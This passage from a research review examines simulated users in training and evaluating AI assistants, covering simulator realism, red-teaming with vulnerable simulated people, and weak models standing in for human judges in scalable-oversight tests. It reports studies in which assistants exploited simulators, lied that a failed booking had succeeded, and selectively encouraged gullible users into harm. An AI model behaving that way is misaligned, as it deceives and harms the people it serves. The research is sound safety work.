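Using larger models as role-players did not produce better assistants by a statistically significant margin. With personas, role-players built on newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the original. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size, and those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the items.

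*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters were not much better than an 8-billion-parameter model at imitating a particular user. A more capable model can write more fluently, but real users often don't write fluently.

#### Unfamiliar simulated users

An assistant might learn the habits of its training partner instead of learning to help. To check for this, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. They also built a second fine-tuned simulator from later conversations with other OpenAI models. The scores below are out of 100.

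| Simulated user in the test | Starting model | Trained with the basic role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored almost 16 points lower with the fine-tuned simulator than with the role-player. Part of this drop is because the fine-tuned simulator is a harder user, since the untrained model also scored about 8 points lower with it. But the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did as well with the basic role-player as the assistant trained with that role-player.

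A developer who tested only with the training partner would have seen the assistant's score rise from 68.5 to 88.5 and expected a much better assistant. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, scores rose by 12 points, yet people had no preference for the trained assistant. The judges in this test had also supplied the training reward, so some of the 12 points may come from overoptimisation.

### How a simulator's errors build up

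A small error early in a conversation can matter more than the same error at the end, because every later message depends on it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on the damage. For a given assistant, the expected total reward with real users and with simulated ones can differ by at most

R × [H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1)]

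where H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward for one turn, and δ measures how far the simulated user's next message differs in distribution from a real user's. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. An error in the first turn counts H times because it can affect the reward in all H turns.

Suppose R = 1 and δ = 0.1 in every turn. Over five turns, the limit is 1.5, or 30% of the largest possible total. Over ten turns, it is 5.5, or 55%. This is the worst case, and many differences between real and simulated users won't affect the reward. For example, a simulated user who writes "colour" where a real one writes "color" adds to δ but probably has no other effect.

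In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an assistant helped a simulated user edit a document. The reward measured how closely the final text matched a known target, so the simulated user's opinion did not affect it directly. Training with a prompted simulator lowered the assistant's score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with a fine-tuned one raised it to 34.6. Training with an unrealistic simulated user can therefore make an assistant worse even when that user does not score the result.

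The researchers say the prompted simulator accepted bad edits and revealed the target text too early, and the assistant learned to exploit this. Revealing the text is the more convincing explanation, because the assistant earned no reward when the simulator approved a bad edit. But on maths problems, training with the prompted simulator raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%, only slightly below the 91.5% reached with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned simulator was also trained on conversations in which another language model played the user, so the experiment is weak evidence about human behaviour.

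### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers.

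The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than real ones. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A typical simulated customer gave a name, email address, order number and date in the first message, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers often suggested another approach. Simulated users in *PRISM-X* were also too cooperative, which changed how flattery developed over a conversation.

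The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with newer models as customers and GPT-5.5 as the agent. It gives the same 63.6% for people, however. If that figure comes from the earlier study, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent, part of the wider gap is due to the better agent.

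A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated customer is realistic. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The success rate with real people isn't a perfect standard either, because the participants were acting out someone else's problem and may have misread or forgotten details that a real customer would know.

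Better prompts may not solve the problem. The researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people and tested it on 50 tasks. The model's messages became more human in some ways, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those it achieved with people.

#### Who should decide whether the task succeeded

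Simulated customers also scored the agent unreliably. After each conversation, people rated the agent, including on its efficiency and whether they would use it again. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Human customers' ratings often contradicted τ-bench's automatic score, which checks whether the agent left the right entries in a database. The customers judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

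Zhou and colleagues take this as a weakness of the automatic score, which can reject a valid alternative solution and doesn't measure how the agent treated the customer. Later audits have also found mistakes in this version of τ-bench. But customers could not see the database, so some may have believed that the agent had changed a flight when it hadn't. A score that faithfully reproduced their ratings would reward the agent for changes it never made. Human ratings are suited to judging manner and effort, but the database is better evidence of whether the flight changed.

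### Deliberately difficult users

Some developers make simulated users harder to serve without waiting for better models of ordinary people. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) introduced simulated users who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, become impatient or send incomplete messages. These users still provide everything the agent needs to complete the task, but leading agents did significantly worse with them. Suh and colleagues based their personas on these four behaviours.

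A developer who writes such personas by hand has to guess how difficult real people are. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces the guess with an automated search:

1. A program writes a set of personas for each task, and simulated customers use them in conversations with an agent.
2. The researchers measure 19 features of the customers' messages, such as their length and how often the customers push back.
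3. They score the program on how human these features look and on how well the personas cover the range of real customers.
4. A language model reads the best and worst conversations and rewrites the program, and the cycle repeats.

The search produced specific instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. In a blind test, 16 people judged these simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real customers (80.0%). The figure for τ-bench's usual simulated customers was 46.5%.

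The researchers then trained two copies of Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations, one with only the usual customers and the other with both usual and difficult ones. The personas changed how customers talked but not what they wanted or what counted as success, so the score again came from outside the simulated user.

In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, against 29.5% for the other agent. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, against 18.6%. The paper's 23% rise in success is relative. The absolute difference is 7 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the chats were split evenly, so it could be due to chance. A comparison within tasks was more favourable, giving the agent trained on the mixture about twice the odds of success.

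The test may also have favored the agent trained on difficult customers. Participants saw the facts of their problem a few at a time, and a language model suggested what they might say or how they might behave. This made them reveal information gradually, as the personas do.

Phan and colleagues trained the simulator itself to be difficult. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations and on what users reported thinking during them, then rewarded it for showing 13 difficult behaviours at suitable moments, including concealing the user's goal, changing requirements and failing to answer questions. The agents were then tested with nine simulated users that none of them had encountered in training. Those trained with this simulator scored 29.5 on average, against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they scored higher with all nine. No people tested the agents,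 and the results with the basic role-player suggest that gains with simulated users may benefit real users less.

### Simulated users who also give the score

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) returned to using one model to both simulate the user and rate the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. The assistant never sees this assessment, but the rating can serve as the assistant's reward.

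The researchers had real messages to train on but no record of what the users were thinking, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the thoughts and ratings. They told it to consider only what a user could notice. On 909 conversations with human ratings, the trained simulators' ratings had a correlation of about 0.4 with people's, which is modest but higher than the 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several simulated users and tested it on WildBench:

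| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | | 28.8% |
| Prompted role-player | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and assessments | The simulated user | 41.4% |

The simulated user's ratings worked as well as the judge's and needed less than half the computing power. The two results differ by less than the variation between repeated tests, so there is no sign that the user's ratings were better.

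These results also give less support to realistic simulators than the earlier experiment did. When Suh and colleagues repeated their training with the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, it met 42.9% of checklist items after training with the fine-tuned simulator, 5.1 points more than after training with the role-player with real openings. The corresponding advantage for Naous and colleagues was 0.8 points. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and rewarded each turn instead of the whole conversation, and either difference could explain the smaller advantage.

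A reward based only on what users can notice can still favour dangerous answers like the one about honey. WildBench can't measure how often this happens, because its checklists assess whether a reply meets a request, not whether the user later regrets following it.

### Which imperfections matter

None of these experiments shows which human imperfections an assistant needs to encounter in training. The fine-tuned simulator differed from the role-players in many ways at once. Its messages were closer to people's in meaning, length, punctuation and rate of typing errors, and it ended conversations at suitable points, which the role-players almost never did. Simulators that matched people better on meaning, message length and when to stop tended to produce better assistants, while matching them on average word length and capitalisation made no clear difference. But only a handful of simulators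 were compared, and the features linked to better assistants may have varied together.

Most of these measures also concern style. A simulator can make typing mistakes at the human rate and still have more knowledge than the people it imitates. The experiments did not test whether simulated users shared people's false beliefs, misread ambiguous instructions or reasoned badly about risk.

Most of the experiments used small assistants, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and a much more capable assistant may already handle vague requests. The human tests were also limited because they were short. Participants in the writing study spent roughly 20 minutes writing messages and choosing between replies, which was too little time to find out whether the assistant's advice was good.

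A developer could study the imperfections separately by having an editor model remove a single imperfection from one fine-tuned simulator's messages before the assistant sees them.

| Imperfection removed | What the editor does | What the assistant might then fail to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Untidy writing | Corrects spelling and grammar but keeps the content | Understanding careless messages |
| Missing information | Adds the facts that the user left out | Asking questions |
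| Giving up early | Replaces a premature exit with another message | Getting to the point |
| False beliefs | Replaces a mistaken reaction with an informed one | Noticing and correcting misunderstandings |

The developer would train one assistant with each of these four versions, another with the unedited messages, and another with messages that the editor had reworded without removing any imperfections. The reworded version is necessary because any editing could make the messages sound less human. Training each assistant twice, once with the simulated user's own ratings as the reward and once with an informed judge's, would take twelve runs. At the roughly 600 GPU-hours per run that Suh and colleagues report, the twelve runs would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, less than they used for their whole project. Removing one imperfection at a time would miss combinations, such as users who are vague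 only when they are impatient.

The human test would be harder. Detecting a win rate of 54% instead of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,200 independent comparisons for each pair of assistants, and several choices by the same person are not fully independent. The writing study had at least 450 choices per pair. Experts would also have to check whether each person ended the conversation with correct information, because testers who don't know about botulism may like the wrong answer.

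The version of the simulated user without false beliefs would be the most informative. If an informed judge scores the assistant during training, removing those beliefs should make the assistant worse, because it would get no practice at correcting them. If the simulated user does the scoring instead, removing them should make the assistant better, because it could no longer earn a reward by agreeing with a mistake. If both predictions held, the developer would have direct evidence for keeping false beliefs in the simulated user's messages but removing their influence on the score.

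## Fallible simulated people in red-teaming and oversight tests

After training an assistant, a developer can also use simulated users with false beliefs to test what it does to people who can be fooled. This is part of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before the public uses it.

Suppose an assistant tells a user that it has booked a flight when the booking has failed. A simulated user who always asks for a confirmation number will expose the lie, but a tired user who takes the assistant's word will arrive at the airport without a ticket. A test in which every user is alert can't show what happens to the tired one. The lie may not even occur in such a test, because the assistant may lie only to users who seem unlikely to check.

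The choice of simulated user changes the results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the same chatbots with psychiatrically vulnerable simulated users and with healthy ones who had the same kinds of aims. The chatbots behaved significantly worse with the vulnerable users.

Copying human weaknesses helps only if the copies are accurate. Suppose 10% of real users would follow a piece of dangerous advice. If 60% of simulated users follow it, the developer will overestimate the risk and may add too many warnings to the assistant's answers. If no simulated users follow it, the developer will underestimate the risk and may release the assistant.

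Rare vulnerabilities are the hardest to simulate accurately. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week reveal a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. They are a small share of all users, and their conversations are too private to share freely. A model with few real examples may produce a caricature, much as digital twins relied on demographic stereotypes.

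### When 2% of users are gullible

In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a few susceptible users can have a large effect (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

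In another setting, users told the assistant about harmful temptations such as drug use. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The others were independent and preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage those users while advising the rest appropriately.

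Such selective harm is easy to miss. If the assistant harmed every gullible user and nobody else, only 2% of conversations would be harmful, and a tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of getting no gullible ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this assistant and the original.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

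The experiment shows what training can do if a few users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them. Williams and colleagues concede that they tested no real users, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. A language model wrote the users' backgrounds to differ between the two groups, and real gullible people may show fewer signs of it. The result still held when the backgrounds no longer described the gullible users as gullible.

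OpenAI also used such ratings, from real users, to train the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. It reported that the update flattered users in general, not that it targeted vulnerable people. Researchers have since simulated vulnerable users in more detail to test finished chatbots.

### What clinicians can confirm

Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the resulting 30 users in Petri, and each user talked to nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns. Chatbots behaved worst with users prone to psychosis or mania, and they tended to behave worse as a conversation went on. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones.

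The researchers took the user's message just before a chatbot's first seriously worrying reply and had a model rewrite it more calmly. The chatbot's new reply was much less worrying. A simulator that expresses distress too calmly could therefore hide a fault in the chatbot.

Twenty-seven clinicians rated the conversations 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% of the 488 exchanges they rated clearly artificial. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every kind of patient. That description is reasonable for the range of possible harms but not for how often they occur. The simulated users were told to provoke a failure, and the conversation stopped once they succeeded. Real people in distress are rarely trying to make a chatbot fail, so they may encounter some of these failures less often.

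Clinicians were less impressed with Bentley and colleagues' simulated users, who varied in suicide risk and in willingness to talk about it. The clinicians rated them 3.43 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. The clinicians' risk ratings matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatches were too low.

Their ratings of how openly the users disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. There were three levels, so random guesses would match about a third of the time. A developer could conclude from such a test that a chatbot copes with reluctant users, even though many of the users meant to be reluctant were not.

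The LLM judge in the same study did much better. Its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. A developer could reasonably trust the judge's assessment of a conversation and still doubt that a real person would have had it.

Simulated clients may also be too forthcoming in counselling practice. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), simulated clients described their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than people playing clients did. With the simulated clients, counsellors reflected facts back more and guided the conversation less. But the study used only one language model, and human role-players are only a substitute for real clients.

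Clinicians' approval is limited evidence that a simulator is realistic. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, four clinicians compared two candidate simulators by reading ten conversations. This can help a developer choose the better simulator, but clinicians may have their own stereotypes of how teenagers talk. *SimAI* (2026) reports strong realism ratings from mental-health professionals, but cautions that these ratings don't establish that the simulator works the way real patients' minds do.

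### Patients who have every symptom

Raters who read one transcript at a time can't tell whether simulated patients are too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared the questionnaire answers of 17 models with those of real people who had the same total score. One of the questionnaires, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Someone who scores 2 on every symptom has the same total, 18, as someone who scores 3 on six symptoms and 0 on the other three, but the two need different questions and perhaps different help.

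The models mostly produced patients of the first kind. Real people with totals from 15 to 24 gave "not at all" as 10–15% of their answers, compared with 0–4.5% for the models. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total. They also exaggerated their symptoms. Models told that they were mildly depressed had a median total of 12, although the band for mild depression ends at 9.

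People who pretend to be ill come closer to real patients' answers than the models do. In one dataset, researchers asked uninjured students to fake an injury to get a tuition discount. These students answered "not at all" to questions about trauma symptoms 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. No model playing an injured student gave that answer more than 37% as often.

This caricature may not be visible in a single transcript, because a patient with every symptom at a moderate level is believable. But testing a chatbot on such patients doesn't show whether it can recognize that a symptom is absent. A chatbot that treated every depressed person as sleeping badly could still pass. Giving the model playing the patient a real person's pattern of symptoms to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Longer personas, larger models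 and more reasoning helped less.

### Persuading simulated people

Other research supports Anthropic's caution about manipulation tests with simulated targets. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 tried to change people's minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." After each of its messages, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back.

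Models that were only prompted to play the target didn't reproduce these patterns. Moore and colleagues built another simulator that tracks a network of related beliefs and updates them after each message. An LLM judge rated its human likeness 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the plain prompted model. The scores are only modest evidence because the judge and the simulator both used versions of GPT-5.4.

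The choice of simulator also affected which persuaders looked dangerous. A naive persuader moved the plain model's beliefs towards the persuader's position (+0.076), but moved the new simulator's beliefs slightly away from it (−0.069). The ranking of leading models as persuaders also changed with the simulator. A developer could therefore approve one model and hold back another because of a quirk in the simulated target.

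Simulated targets also respond to different kinds of argument than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used an online forum where people say whether a reply has changed their view. Models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than those people did. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, appeals to authority were even associated with slightly less persuasion. A red team that relied on simulated targets might therefore worry about an assistant that invents credentials and overlook one that plays on people's fears.

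Some of the mismatch comes from errors in the simulated people's starting opinions. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to predict participants' starting opinions. Only some models matched how participants changed their minds, and only when they had realistic starting opinions.

### Two readers of the same advice

A tester can give the same text to two simulated people, one built to reason well and the other to reason badly, instead of imitating particular people. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, used this method to look for advice that is factually sound but misleadingly worded.

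The study began with human participants who reported medical training. They answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases, averaged across models, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. One participant abandoned the right answer about a patient's earwax after the AI raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss.

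Both simulated decision-makers were DeepSeek-V3.1 with different prompts. The "rational" one had instructions to weigh evidence by the rules of probability. The "behavioural" one had a list of six biases to show, such as anchoring on the first thing it read. The models that wrote the advice all had the same neutrally worded facts in the first test and chose their own facts in the second.

| Model that wrote the advice | Rational, same facts | Behavioural, same facts | Rational, own facts | Behavioural, own facts | People who changed a right answer to a wrong one |
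|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 85.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | 87.3% | 85.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 81.5% | 77.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 78.7% | 72.4% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 76.8% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% | 6.6% |

Cheng and colleagues treat the gap in accuracy between the two decision-makers as the harm done by the wording. With the same facts, the gap was close to zero for the larger models and about six points for two of the small ones.

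The gap probably measures more than wording. The rational reader's accuracy varied widely depending on which model wrote the text, even though the models had the same facts. The texts must therefore have differed in more than tone, most likely in which answer they recommended. A reader told to anchor on the AI's recommendation will do worse whenever that recommendation is wrong, even if the language is neutral.

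In a separate check that points the same way, the researchers wrote neutral and slanted versions of 60 medical decisions and had a language model label whether each reader showed the bias that the slanted wording was meant to trigger. The model found the bias in the behavioural reader 91% of the time with neutral wording and 92–94% with slanted wording. It found the bias in the rational reader 87% of the time with neutral wording and less often with slanted wording. If the behavioural reader seems biased whatever it reads, a tester can't learn much from it about the effect of a particular phrase.

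The gap also didn't closely track the harm to people. Tülu's advice led to the most harmful changes among participants, but when the models chose their own facts, its gap was only about half that of Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison is rough because the human figures rest on a few cases per model. Cheng and colleagues say they meant the two readers as cheap probes, not as copies of human decision-makers. The readers could help a developer choose which texts to test on people.

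### Weak models as judges

Some tests need a simulated judge instead of a simulated user. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do, and AISI's worry about systematic human error applies to these checks too. Trying each method on people is slow, so *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges.

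Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about questions with two possible answers, and judges such as GPT-3.5 and the small model Gemma 7B had to pick the right answer. In "consultancy", Gemini argued for one answer and the judge questioned it. In "debate", two copies of Gemini argued for opposite answers. As a baseline, the judge answered without help.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat the baseline when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, except with Gemma 7B as the judge. Debate helped little or not at all on questions where nobody had extra information.

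The AI consultant could also choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Judges then believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against its choice, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Using models as judges has advantages. The researchers could compare methods on nine sets of questions with about five million model calls, a scale no human study could match. And a weaker model actually knows less than the AI it judges, as a person might one day.

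But a weak model doesn't make the same mistakes as a person. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw. In the other 12, about common misconceptions, the most frequent cause was an ambiguous question. Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, and asking them to reason step by step either made no clear difference or made them less accurate.

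People make logical errors too, but they also get tired and come to trust a machine that has usually been right. The judges also have some faults that are unlikely in people. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, and the researchers suspect the judges preferred text from their own model family. A weak model may also have learned the same falsehoods as the strong one from similar training data, and would then accept them without persuasion.

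### People as judges

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested human judges who knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time. Reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

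The second study gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial view, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

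The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and people who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every AI answer without doing any research would have scored 75%. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

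After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

Some increase would be reasonable even without bias. Suppose an amateur's search turns up nothing against a right answer 90% of the time, and nothing against a wrong answer 80% of the time. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing should become slightly more confident:

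(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 77%

They should do so whether or not the answer is right, because they can't tell the two cases apart. The study can't separate bias from the difficulty of the research, because it had no group who did the research without first seeing the AI's answer. Either way, the practical problem is that 20 minutes of checking often left people more confident in a mistake.

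Recchia and colleagues also offer a new explanation for an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants did worse the longer they talked to the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others, this strategy scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, even if the person never finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

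The null results apply only to simple methods, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Debate may do better. Recchia and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which debate beat consultancy when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues got the same result with simulated judges. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a leading model that chose its own answer.

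A simulated judge could not have produced the findings about research. Its builder would have had to decide beforehand how much it trusts the AI, how long it searches and what it concludes when it finds nothing, and the trial measured these very behaviors. Without such decisions, a model playing a freelancer might well know too much about surgery, since simulated people tend to be hyper-rational.

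Human trials can also show why a method fails. The weak models and the freelancers both tended to accept wrong answers from an AI that had chosen which answer to defend. When the strongest simulated judge made a mistake on a logic puzzle, it had usually mishandled an argument it was given, so better logic might have prevented the mistake. The freelancers often weren't given a counterargument and didn't find one themselves. Better logic would have done little to help them, but in the first study, reading arguments for both answers had helped people when the AI was wrong.

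## How a lab could validate either choice

Trials like the one with freelancers are too slow to repeat for every simulator. But a lab can use about a thousand items to find out which human errors a simulator copies, if each item has two labels. One is an ordinary label from the kind of person the simulator stands for, which the lab uses to check whether the simulator is faithful. The other is a reference label, which it uses to check whether the simulator is correct.

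### Two yardsticks for the same items

Suppose a lab has 1,000 pairs of answers, and people choose the worse answer in 200 of them. The lab tests a perfect judge, which always picks the better answer, and an imitator, which gives the human label 80% of the time and the opposite label otherwise.

| | Perfect judge | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on all pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with reference labels | 100% | 68% |
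| Agreement with people on the 200 pairs they got wrong | 0% | 80% |

With human labels alone, the lab couldn't tell the two apart. Yet researchers often check an LLM judge this way. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71, close to the kappa between two people. This is good evidence that the judge could replace one of the annotators, but weaker evidence that its labels are correct.

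LLM judges can agree well with humans overall and still often reject one kind of correct answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM judges marking answers to riddles agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.8). But the judges rejected 25–29% of valid alternatives to the expected answer, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers.

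Adding a second judge would not have revealed most of these mistakes, because the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different, cheaper kind of automated judge. The standard was human ratings, so some of those "errors" may have been the raters' mistakes. Disagreement between judges is still useful for deciding where to direct human effort. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about whether an answer was right 8.4 times as often when the judges disagreed.

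A lab should also get reference labels for a random sample of items, not only for those where models and annotators disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which the best models disagreed with the annotators, and found that the annotators had made many of the mistakes. Crediting the models for these cases would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the paper warns against doing so because nobody had checked the cases where the models and the annotators agreed, and both could be wrong there.

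A model can also be correct when it agrees little with people. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models highlighted problems in texts, and even the highlights that the researchers judged correct had only a 24% overlap with those made by people. Annotators may reasonably mark the same fault in different places, or notice different faults. But when an item has no right answer, such as whether someone likes blunt replies, the lab can only compare the model's answers with people's.

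### Measuring shared mistakes

With both labels, a lab can count the items that both people and the simulator get wrong. For example, people might err on 200 of 1,000 items, the simulator on 150, and both on 60.

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator right | 710 | 140 |
| Simulator wrong | 90 | 60 |

The 60 are human errors that the simulator reproduces, the 140 are human errors that it leaves out, and the 90 are simulator artefacts. People and the simulator are both right or both wrong on 770 items, so their observed agreement is 0.77. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree this often by chance:

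0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

Error consistency is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the simulator achieves:

kappa = (0.77 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.21

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this use of Cohen's kappa to compare people with image-recognition networks. The networks made very similar errors to one another. But on two kinds of altered image, including line drawings, their errors overlapped with people's hardly more than chance would predict. Accuracy alone could not have shown this, because two systems can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

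A kappa of 0.21 is low, but it means that errors coincide more often than chance predicts. A negative kappa would mean they coincide less often. There are 60 shared errors, and chance would produce about 30. Still, the simulator reproduces only 30% of the human errors, and most of its own errors are artefacts.

The maximum here is 0.83 instead of 1 because the simulator makes too few errors to match all of people's errors. The error consistency between two people is a more useful ceiling. If that is 0.25, a simulator at 0.21 predicts one person's mistakes nearly as well as another person would, but if it is 0.70, the same simulator imitates people's mistakes poorly.

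For a corrected simulator, the lab should look at the error counts first, because an excellent simulator and a useless one can have the same kappa. An excellent one that makes only ten errors, all shared with people, has a kappa of 0.08, and so could a useless one that makes hundreds of errors of its own.

The measure needs a reasonable number of mistakes to be reliable. With 100 items and the same error rates, six errors would be shared where chance predicts three, but unrelated errors would overlap that much about one time in twenty. Geirhos and colleagues also advise shuffling the order of the items for each person. Otherwise everyone gets tired at the same point, and the shared errors reflect fatigue rather than anything about the items.

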